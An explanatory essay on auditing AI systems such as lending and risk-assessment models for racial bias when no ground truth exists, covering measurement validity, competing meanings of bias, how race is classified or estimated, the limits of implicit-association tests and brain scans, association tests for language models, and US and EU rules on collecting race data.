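# Detecting and correcting racial bias in AI systems without an objective ground truth

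## What an audit for racial bias compares, and what it cannot observe

Lenders, employers and courts use AI systems to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, how well a candidate would do a job, or whether a defendant will offend again. An audit for racial bias systematically checks whether such a system treats or affects racial groups differently. Ideally, an auditor would compare the system's estimates with the ground truth, the correct value of whatever the system is supposed to predict. Nobody has that value for creditworthiness or dangerousness, so auditors use substitutes, and their findings can be no more reliable than those substitutes.

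Suppose a woman asks an online lender for $10,000. From her income, debts and repayment history, a model estimates an 18 percent chance that she will default within two years. The lender declines everyone above 15 percent, so it declines her. To find out whether race affected the decision, an auditor would want five things.

1. Her race. The lender may have no record of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend relying on what people report about themselves, but concede that such reports are often unavailable, and that the meaning of a racial category varies across cultures and over time.
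2. The score and the decision. The lender has both on file, and the auditor can simply look them up.
3. The outcome. Had the lender approved her, its books would in time show a default or a repaid loan. It declined her, so they will show neither.
4. The construct, meaning the quantity that the outcome stands for and that nobody can observe directly. Here it is creditworthiness. A default is an entry in a ledger, and a reliable borrower can default after a car accident.
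5. A standard of comparison. If her group fares worse, worse than what? No amount of searching will turn this one up, because somebody has to choose it.

The choice of baseline can decide a discrimination case. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes a dispute over four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents say that a race-neutral admissions policy aims to disadvantage Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American children did well relative to the applicant pool. But their share of places fell compared with past intakes after the district began to weigh poverty at applicants' schools. Under the current rules, children at affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores than others to enter the admissions lottery. In October 2026 the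 Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, which is a legal question that better data cannot settle.

### Four things called bias

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) traces much of the confusion over criminal-justice risk scores to people using the word "fairness" for different concepts. The word "bias" is similarly ambiguous and has at least four meanings. Prejudice is an attitude toward a group. Discrimination is deciding someone's case differently because of race. A disparity is a difference in results between groups. The fourth meaning is prediction error that differs by group, as when a model misjudges Black applicants more often than white ones.

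A lender with 100 Black and 100 white applicants could show any one of prejudice, discrimination, unequal results and unequal errors without the other three. Suppose that 70 people in each group would repay, and the lender's model approves exactly those people. If the owner despises Black people but never handles an application, the lender shows only prejudice. Now suppose the owner has no such attitude, but the lender requires a higher income from Black applicants and a longer job history from white applicants, because those two rules happened to fit its old records. If each rule still picks out the right 70 people, results and errors are equal, but the lender has discriminated by applying different rules to each race.

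A disparity can occur without unequal error. Suppose the lender again applies one rule to everyone, and 80 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants would repay, perhaps because their incomes differ. A model that identifies every one of them correctly approves 80 white applicants and 60 Black applicants. Unequal error can also occur without a disparity. Suppose again that 70 in each group would repay and the lender approves 70 in each, but Black applicants have thinner credit files. The lender approves the 70 white applicants who would repay, but among Black applicants it approves 10 who default and turns away 10 who would have repaid.

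An auditor needs different information to identify each of these four. Computing a disparity requires only race and decisions, while measuring unequal error also requires outcomes. To identify discrimination, the auditor needs some knowledge of how the system reached its decisions. Prejudice is a state of mind, so a lender's database does not record it.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that a real model can act like the lender with two rules. It can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules. Ferrara proposes comparing explanations instead of results. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If it does better than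 chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This test is strict. When incomes differ between groups, the contributions of income will usually differ too, so the second model could beat chance even if the lender applies one rule to everybody. Whether that should count as different treatment depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for the decision, which the test does not determine.

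US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of race, from disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that burdens one group more and lacks adequate justification. A disparity alone is therefore not disparate impact. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment, starting with Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, and in housing, but it has never ruled on them in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, takes the position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, that the credit statute does not authorize such claims.

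The CFPB's rule took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide that also calls it unclear whether courts will agree. Two organizations sued in October to stop the rule, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* on behalf of a group that represents them. Other agencies are making similar changes. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission no longer enforces disparate-impact claims, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the federal employment regulator as close to dropping its guidelines on hiring. These changes don't affect how an auditor computes a disparity, but fewer federal officials will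 act on it.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Creditworthiness, like intelligence, political ideology and social status, can't be observed directly. Social scientists have long measured such quantities with measurement modeling, which Jacobs and Wallach apply to the study of fairness. The researcher starts with the unobservable quantity, called a construct, and operationalizes it by stating assumptions that link it to things people can observe. Those assumptions, written as a statistical model, are the measurement model. One criticism of computer scientists is that they tend to skip this step and treat the proxy, the observable stand-in, as if it were the construct.

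Even height requires assumptions. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th reading with a ruler is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error of that reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings closes in on *h*. But suppose the heights come from dating websites. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height there, men more often and by more. Write *h_g* for the true average height in group *g* and *b_g* for the group's average overstatement. The average reported height then closes in on *h_g + b_g*, however many profiles the researcher collects. More data yields a more precise wrong answer, and a comparison of men with women is off by the difference between the two *b*'s. Replace height with creditworthiness and sex with race, and this is the auditor's problem, except that nobody can fetch a ruler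 to find out how large the *b*'s are.

Researchers test a measurement model for reliability and validity. A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, provided the thing being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher whose score from a model of "teacher effectiveness" rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, although few teachers improve that fast. A reliable measurement can still be invalid, as when a bathroom scale always reads five pounds heavy.

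Construct validity is the harder question of whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. It comes in degrees, and there are several kinds of evidence for it. Face validity is a rough check of whether the scores look plausible. Content validity is whether the proxy covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in the US justice system, counts a person as a recidivist if they are arrested again within two years. Arrest has poor content validity as a measure of crime because some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest.

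A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, established measures of the same construct. Auditors should be wary of such agreement because the measures may share a flaw. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with the scores of other tools that also count arrests, but that would be weak evidence that the scores are valid.

Discriminant validity requires that a measure follow other constructs only as far as they are really related, and predictive validity that it predict relevant facts that did not go into it. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate both with a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that selected US patients for extra medical care. The developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, which is odd given how much worse the health of Black Americans is on average. So Obermeyer and colleagues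 looked at patients' actual health, which the model had not used, and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not in comparable health. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. (Hypothesis validity, a close relative of predictive validity, is a measure's ability to bear out substantive hypotheses about the construct, for example that people of lower social status tend to be less healthy.)

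Consequential validity, the last kind, concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. When school districts tied jobs to the teacher scores, schools began to teach to the test. How a measure is used can affect its accuracy because use changes the thing measured. A test score is weaker evidence about teaching once teachers aim to raise it.

The patient-care study is encouraging because it exposed a bad proxy without anyone knowing any patient's true need. The researchers compared the proxy with health records, a second measure with different faults. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so their records can understate how sick they are.

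### Two assumptions about the same gap

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes two spaces. The "construct space" places people according to the true features on which one would like to decide, so the distance between two people is how much they really differ for the task. The "observed space" places the same people according to their records, which may show years of experience in place of knowledge of a job or, in one of the paper's examples, a family history of crime in place of propensity to commit crime. The paper defines decisions as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar ones. But a lender has only the observed space to work with, so it must assume something about how the two spaces are related.

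One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people in the construct space is within a small amount, such as 0.01, of their distance in the observed space. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that racial groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. People who assume this generally also believe in what Friedler and colleagues call structural bias, which means that observation distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them.

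The right lending policy depends on whether the records are accurate. If they are, the lender should make similar decisions for people with similar records. If the groups are alike and the records are distorted, that policy carries the distortion into the decisions, so the lender should instead make sure the groups get similar results overall. (The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for comparing selection rates in hiring, implicitly assumes the second case.) But equalizing results when the records are accurate means that equally creditworthy people get different answers.

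The records cannot show which assumption is true, and *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses arrests to explain why. If, to use invented numbers, police re-arrest 20 of 100 people released from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, perhaps 40 people in A and 60 in B committed new crimes, and the police caught half of the offenders in each group. Or perhaps 40 people in each group committed new crimes, and the police caught half of the offenders in A and three quarters in B. Leaving false arrests aside, both histories produce the same records. Many others would too, because the recorded rate is the rate of offending multiplied by the chance that an offender gets caught, and both are unknown. Records on a million people would make the 20 and 30 percent more precise but would not separate these two factors.

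Both assumptions may be wrong. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that groups may truly differ while the records exaggerate the difference. They add that people who suspect distorted records often assume equality in practice because they know nothing about the construct space.

Evidence from outside the audited data can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, function differently for African American test takers. This is a reason to distrust a racial gap in verbal scores, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap is spurious.

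"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim, which no evidence could refute. On this reading, the groups may well differ by the time of the decision, but because of circumstances outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the neighborhood school, and the decision maker should not hold those circumstances against people. The mathematics is the same as before. The moral claim is easier to defend for a college, which can look for potential and then teach, than for a lender, who loses the money whatever the reason for the default.

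## Why biology supplies no measure of race or of prejudice

When a lender's files omit an applicant's race, an auditor cannot determine it with a DNA test. Racial categories fit human genetic variation poorly, and people who discriminate react to what they see and hear, whatever the applicant's genes. A brain scan also cannot establish whether a loan officer rejected the applicant out of prejudice. Prejudice must have some basis in the brain, but the instruments for detecting it are too noisy to diagnose a person and only weakly predict what that person will do.

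### Genetic clusters and census boxes

*Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (National Academies, 2023) reports that the genomes of two people differ at about 1 site in 1,000, or some three million positions. The figure is 3 in 1,000 for chimpanzees and 10 in 1,000 for fruit flies. According to the report, when geneticists group people by geographic origin, the differences between groups are much smaller than the differences within them. Most of the common variants occur in several parts of the world, and their frequencies change gradually with distance. The changes are slightly sharper across oceans and mountains, but they don't follow racial lines. Very few variants are common in one large region and absent elsewhere, and those few include variants in genes that affect resistance to infectious disease.

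Genetic differences that are slight at any one site can still, taken together, reveal where a person's ancestors lived. Suppose 60 percent of people in one population carry a certain variant, and 40 percent of people in another do. Guessing someone's population from that variant works 60 percent of the time. With 100 such variants, inherited independently, people from the first population carry about 60 and people from the second about 40. A guess based on the count is then right about 98 percent of the time.

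The committee accepts that geneticists can measure a person's similarity to others in this way. But a program that assigns someone to a group takes the group's name from the people it compares them with. Average differences between distant groups will appear whether a researcher divides humanity into 2, 3 or 20 "races", so they don't show that the boundaries already existed. The National Academies recommend that researchers stop using race as a proxy for genetic variation and not infer a person's genetic ancestry from race, even if self-reported.

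The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer draws a different conclusion from similar data. In *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), he takes the official US categories as a guide to what Americans mean by race. He then uses a 2002 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran a clustering program on 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. When set to find five clusters, the program separated Africans, East Asians, Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, and a large group spanning Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. Spencer argues that the five official races refer to these populations, and that race in this sense is therefore biologically real. He does not infer that the groups differ in intelligence, character or anything else of social importance. The data are also consistent with the committee's account, since Rosenberg and colleagues found 93 to 95 percent of the variation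 within populations.

US racial categories match genetic clusters imperfectly. People from India check "Asian" on a US form but fall into the cluster with Europeans. Researchers also choose the number of clusters, and when Rosenberg and colleagues chose six, the program split off the Kalash, a small population in northern Pakistan. The official categories can change without any genetic change, as they did in 2024 when the US government added a Middle Eastern or North African category. A defender of Spencer could reply that a word can refer to a real population even when officials define it badly.

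Even if Spencer is right, that would not help the auditor much, because a loan officer who turns away Black applicants is reacting to a face, a voice, a name or an address. A man with mostly European ancestry whom everyone takes for Black will be treated the same way, and a DNA test would put him in the wrong group for the audit.

### Whose classification?

An auditor who rejects genes as a measure of race still has to decide whose opinion of a person's race to record. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) adapts a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth, who treats race as several variables that can conflict for the same person.

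| Kind of data | How researchers collect it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box checked on a form | Population counts, disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's judgment | Discrimination, criminal-justice outcomes |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
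| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination |

The choice between self-reported and perceived race changes the size of the measured disparity. Suppose 100 loan applicants describe themselves as Black, and loan officers perceive 80 of them as Black and 20 as white. The officers approve 50 percent of the applicants they perceive as Black and 70 percent of those they perceive as white, so the approval rate for self-described Black applicants is 54 percent. If the officers perceive every self-described white applicant as white, an auditor using self-reported race finds a gap of 16 percentage points, while the gap by perceived race is 20 points. Both figures are correct, but only the 20-point gap measures how the officers respond to race.

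Self-reported race can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research which found that it responds to people's class position and to whether they have been arrested. This complicates audits of tools that predict arrests, because the outcome may influence the variable that sorts people into groups. Official practice has also changed, with the US census switching from interviewers' judgments to self-identification in 1960. A federal directive of 1977 set out five groups, one of them Hispanic, and a 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and let people choose more than one race.

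In the field's most famous dispute, nobody seems to know who classified the defendants by race. ProPublica journalists used the sheriff's records to compare the scores that COMPAS gave to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists, Jeff Larson, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had determined anyone's race. Police records of race may rest on what people report about themselves, older state records or an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told the same researchers that a person's recorded race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction.

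Researchers rarely explain how they choose racial categories. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, 2023) summarizes a review of 60 papers on race from the early years of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. The papers used 14 different racial schemes, sometimes more than one in the same paper. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their scheme, and some of the reasons were practical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. Abdu does not consider variety a fault in itself, since different problems may call for different groups. But two audits of the same system may disagree only because they sort people differently.

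Hanna and colleagues object that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like a blood type. They describe race as a relation between people that institutions create and maintain. On their view, a column headed "race" can lead readers to attribute a disparity to the people in the column, when the cause may be how lenders, police and schools have treated them. Their objection also applies to causal claims, because if race shapes where people live, study and work, it makes little sense to imagine two people who are identical except for race.

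Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality in its data, while one that uses race must rely on categories that are unequal by definition. They propose that software derive "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that people would read such groups as races anyway, and that groups derived from housing might mean little in a courtroom. They want to keep measuring race, but with an account of who assigned the categories and why. This seems right for an audit, since an auditor checking whether a bank's staff discriminate needs race as the staff see it, while self-reports are enough to study how people who call themselves Black fare under an automated system. When self-reports are unavailable, auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses.

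### Skin tone and X-rays

Skin color is the nearest thing to a physical measure. A device that records color can place skin on a continuous scale, the individual typology angle:

*ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π*

Here *L\** is lightness from 0 to 100, and *b\** is how yellow the skin is. With *b\** at 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45 degrees, which counts as light skin, and a lightness of 35 gives −45 degrees, which counts as dark. Most researchers have only photographs, so they ask people to match a face to a chart. The Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, began as a dermatologist's guide to how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-shade scale with Google, which released it in 2022.

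In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale instead of racial labels, which they considered too unstable. They tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Skin tone suited this test because it is visible in a photograph, and the photograph was the programs' only input.

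Looking at differences in appearance can also expose discrimination that comparing racial averages would miss. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji, 2021) cites a study by Blair and colleagues in which Black and white defendants received similar sentences, but within each group those with more Afrocentric features received harsher ones.

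Skin tone is not the same as race. Many people in southern India have darker skin than many African Americans, and lighting can change how skin looks in a photograph by several shades. Most credit models don't use photographs at all.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) reports that models can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. This may seem to suggest that biology supplies a measure of race after all. On X-rays, the models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers looked for an explanation in other patient traits, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases gave 0.61. The models still worked when the researchers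 cropped the images or degraded them until a human could hardly recognize an X-ray.

The models learned from patients' self-reported race, so they could exploit anything that differs on average between people who report different races, including diet, medical history and the hospital's equipment. William Lotter's later paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), traced part of the signal to how technicians take and process the images. A model can predict a social category from its correlates in a scan, just as it can often predict a person's income from a postal code, so these results don't show that race is biological. Since the models were trained to reproduce self-reports, they can't serve as a check on them either.

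If a model can recover race from a blurred X-ray, a lender cannot assume that its own model is blind to race just because race was deleted from the data. However, a high AUC for predicting race does not show whether a model uses race in its decisions.

### Timing prejudice

Psychologists have long suspected that people understate their prejudices when asked, so the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is designed to measure prejudice without asking about it. It is based on the idea that people sort things faster when two categories that share a key are ones they associate with each other. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) used the race version described here, which has seven blocks.

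1. In block 1, the participant sorts faces, pressing one key for Black people and another for white people.
2. In block 2, the same keys sort good words, such as "joyful", from bad ones, such as "poison".
3. Blocks 3 and 4 combine the tasks. Black faces share a key with good words, and white faces share one with bad words.
4. Block 5 repeats the faces with the keys swapped.
5. In blocks 6 and 7, Black faces share a key with bad words, and white faces with good words.

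Only the combined blocks count. The researcher discards responses slower than ten seconds and drops anyone who answered in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since such people are just hammering the keys. The score is

*D = (mean time with Black and good together − mean time with white and good together) / standard deviation of the response times*

Suppose someone averages 840 milliseconds when Black faces share a key with good words and 700 when white faces do. Dividing the 140-millisecond difference by the standard deviation of their times, 400, gives a score of 0.35. The division keeps slow, erratic responders from getting large scores just because all their times vary more. The usual procedure computes this ratio separately for blocks 3 and 6 and for blocks 4 and 7, then averages the two. A positive score indicates a preference for white people, and the 1,472 volunteers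 who took the race version for Axt and colleagues also averaged 0.35.

Researchers dispute whether a score of zero on the Implicit Association Test means no preference. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis by Blanton and colleagues that put the neutral point about half a standard deviation above zero. If that is correct, the test overstates the share of people who prefer white people by about 30 percent. Greenwald, who co-invented the test, and his coauthors defend zero as the neutral point with a meta-analysis of 36 studies whose results fit a theory that requires zero to mean no preference.

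Axt and colleagues also gave volunteers a version of the test that shows only Black faces and measures how easily people pair them with good and bad words. The average score was −0.14, which would mean that the volunteers had more positive than negative associations with Black people. The researchers warn that zero is harder to interpret on a test with only one group. Still, the average scores on two tests of the same supposed attitude, given to people from the same pool, fell on opposite sides of zero.

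The test is also not very reliable. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of .50 across 58 studies between first and second sittings, and Axt and colleagues found .35 across their ten topics. At .50, people who score one standard deviation above average can expect to score only half a standard deviation above it next time. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that one sitting cannot diagnose an individual. They compare the test to a blood-pressure reading, which doctors repeat, and cite data in which the average of eight sittings reached a reliability of .89.

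A reliable score would still have to predict something. Axt and colleagues compared the IAT scores of more than 120,000 participants with 250 outcomes, such as support for policies and past contact with the group in question. The average correlation was .079 over all topics and .12 for race. Squaring these correlations shows that IAT scores accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in outcomes overall and about 1.4 percent for race. All the outcomes were self-reports. The test might better predict behavior that people don't control, such as body language, but the study didn't measure such behavior.

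The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks that even these figures make the test look better than it is. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), he argues that the IAT measures the same attitudes as a questionnaire, only with more error. He and two of his critics, Vianello and Bar-Anan, disagree about how to model the data. They analyzed the same dataset with structural equation models, which combine several noisy measures to estimate an unobserved quantity. In the critics' model, hidden racial attitudes predict how much contact people have with another race, even after accounting for self-reports (a coefficient of −0.12). In Schimmack's model the coefficient is 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schimmack says that his model is simpler and fits better. He also argues that a meta-analysis favorable to the test implies that even a perfectly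 reliable IAT would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in behavior beyond what self-reports explain.

The best reply to Schimmack is a set of studies by Kurdi and colleagues. They reasoned that a general test of attitudes toward Black people would poorly predict a specific judgment, so they built an IAT about hair. The participants, 2,552 white Americans across all the studies, sorted drawings of the same dark-skinned women with straight or curly hair, then gave their views on a real lawsuit over discrimination against Afrocentric hair. In two of the studies, the hair test predicted support for the Black plaintiff beyond what two questionnaires and the ordinary race IAT predicted. This is evidence against the claim that such tests never add anything, but the studies measured only opinions about one lawsuit, and the researchers had tailored the test to it.

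The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for an audit. Schimmack's opponents have shown at most that scores carry some extra information about groups of people. They agree that one score does not establish an individual's attitude, and an auditor who wants to explain why a particular loan officer rejected a particular applicant would need to know far more than the officer's attitude.

### Prejudice in the scanner

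Brain imaging seemed to offer a way to measure prejudice without questionnaires or keyboard tests. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, and most of the early work on race looked at the amygdala, which helps people learn and express fear, among other things. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* (Chekroud, Everett and colleagues, 2014) covers these studies. In the first, Hart and colleagues (2000) showed Black and white participants faces of both races. Amygdala responses did not differ at first, but after a break they had faded more for faces of the participant's own race. Phelps and colleagues then found that white participants with higher IAT scores had a larger gap between their amygdala responses to unfamiliar Black and white faces. With famous, well-liked faces, there was no consistent pattern.

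Chekroud and colleagues argue that the amygdala's response to Black faces reflects perceived threat, not group membership as many readers assumed, because people in the United States learn from their culture to associate Black men with danger. Their strongest evidence is a study by Lieberman and colleagues in which African American participants also responded more to African American faces, which a reaction to outsiders would not explain. In another study, darker-skinned white faces drew a stronger response than lighter-skinned ones. In an experiment on attention, white participants' eyes went to the faces of young Black men, but not when the men in the pictures were looking away. This fits the threat explanation because looking away makes a person less threatening without changing their race.

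According to the review, this interpretation rests on little data. One influential study scanned seven people, and the difference reversed when they judged whether the person pictured would like a certain vegetable instead of the person's age. Another scanned 13 people and found a difference only when the faces appeared for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for conscious recognition. Hatzenbuehler, Mclaughlin and colleagues (2022), in *Community-level explicit racial prejudice potentiates whites’ neural responses to black faces*, pooled 22 American studies and still had only 481 participants. They found that a stronger response to Black faces in the right amygdala and two other regions was more common in studies from counties where people expressed more prejudice. That may explain some of the conflicting results, and it means the same experiment could give different results elsewhere. All 22 studies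 came from areas with less expressed prejudice than the average US county.

Kubota (2024), in *Uncovering Implicit Racial Bias in the Brain*, reports that researchers now agree the amygdala is not the primary source of implicit bias. The difference in its response to Black and white faces frequently disappears when participants know something else about the people they are looking at. When the difference does appear, it may reflect a learned stereotype or the participant's worry about seeming prejudiced. The scan cannot distinguish between these nearly opposite explanations. Regions involved in self-control also contribute, so a strong response may come from someone who is working hard to be fair.

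Most of these studies also do not test whether the brain response predicts discrimination. Chekroud and colleagues mention one exception, in which differences in brain activity predicted how much money people awarded in hypothetical employment-discrimination cases. Kubota, a neuroscientist who is optimistic about the field, concedes that nobody yet knows how well scans predict discrimination outside the laboratory.

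### Association tests for language models

A language model has no amygdala, and its response times reveal nothing about its associations, but researchers have adapted the IAT to it anyway. The earliest version works on word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). For a name *w*, the test computes

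*s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words*

The embedding test then subtracts the average of *s* over typically Black names from the average over typically white names, and divides the result by the standard deviation of *s* across all the names. This gave 1.41 for embeddings trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web, while the original IAT study found 1.17 with human participants. The two figures measure different things, because the IAT compares the difference with how much people vary, and the embedding test compares it with how much names vary.

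*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) tested whether bias measured in embeddings predicts bias in a model's decisions. In hundreds of models trained to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, it found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. An auditor who judged a system by its embeddings could therefore pass a biased system or reject an unbiased one.

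Many companies don't let outsiders see their models' internal numbers, so newer tests use ordinary prompts. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave each model two group labels, such as "black" and "white", and a list of words, and told it to write one of the labels after each word. Their score adds the share of pleasant words among those labeled "white" to the share of unpleasant words among those labeled "black", then subtracts 1. If the list has eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, a model that labels six pleasant and two unpleasant words "white", and the rest "black", scores 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Even-handed labeling scores 0, and the maximum is 1.

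Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Developers had trained these models to avoid prejudiced statements, and the models look unbiased on standard benchmarks, but the word test found widespread stereotyped associations. In a companion test of decisions, a model might write short profiles of two managers, Ben and Julia, and then decide which should lead a workshop on work and which a workshop on home life. The word scores predicted these decisions better than embedding scores did.

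That is better evidence of predictive validity than the embedding test has, but the decisions closely resembled the word lists, much as the hair IAT resembled the hair lawsuit. The test also forces a choice between two people. Bai and colleagues report that such comparisons reveal more bias than asking a model to assess each person alone, as a lender's model usually does. A high score is a good reason to examine a system's decisions, for instance by changing the name on an application and running it again, but it can't replace examining them.

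### What a perfect measure would leave open

Even a scanner that measured prejudice without error would often fail to show whether a model is biased, because an auditor could scan only the people behind the model. The developers who used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need could have passed the scan, and their model would still have overlooked sick Black patients. The bigoted owner who never handles an application would fail the scan, even though the owner's prejudice may never affect a decision.

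A scanner that could detect prejudice would be most useful where a model learned from human decisions. If it showed that some of the loan officers whose past approvals trained the model were prejudiced, the auditor would know to distrust their records. But two prejudiced officers could have identical scans even if one had always followed the rules and the other had turned away every third qualified Black applicant. To find out which applications to correct, the auditor would still have to compare the decisions themselves.

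A lender discriminates if it charges Black borrowers higher rates only because it expects them to compare fewer offers, even though brain scans of its employees might show no sign of prejudice.

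## Estimating race from names and addresses

Many auditors have no record of people's race. US lenders may ask about race only in a few circumstances, chiefly for mortgage applications, and European law restricts how all organizations use racial data. Auditors can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, but estimates that are correct for nine people in ten can still make a racial gap look much smaller or larger than it is.

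### Rules on collecting race data

In the United States, the restriction is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of a federal manual for bank examiners, says that a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless another rule requires it. Mortgages are the main exception. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, an official interpretation, says that lenders subject to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 rule, created another exception, which lets lenders collect data on race to test their own compliance, but kept the general ban.

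Small-business loans will be the next exception. Congress ordered lenders to collect these data in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* lists a final rule dated May 1, 2026. Lenders must begin collecting the data in January 2028 and reporting them in 2029, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The rule applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year. The 2023 version set the minimum at 100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Car loans, credit cards and personal loans remain under the ban.

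In the European Union, racial or ethnic origin is one of the "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally gave one such ground to providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with a broader provision, Article 4a, which also covers providers of systems that are not high-risk and deployers (organizations that use AI systems). Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions.

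1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organization protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorized people can see the data, and the organization documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
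6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have served.

The processing must also be strictly necessary. The article allows deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to check for bias but does not require them to. The IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also postponed the duties for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027.

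Some of these conditions make an audit harder. Read literally, the fourth would keep the data from an outside auditor. Under the fifth, a company that has corrected one version of its model may have no race data left to check the next. But in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that the exception have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

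Recording applicants' race raises privacy concerns, because the file can leak and a lender can use it to discriminate. The records may also be wrong, incomplete or too coarse. Some applicants decline to answer, and a box marked "Asian" combines people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, whose circumstances differ.

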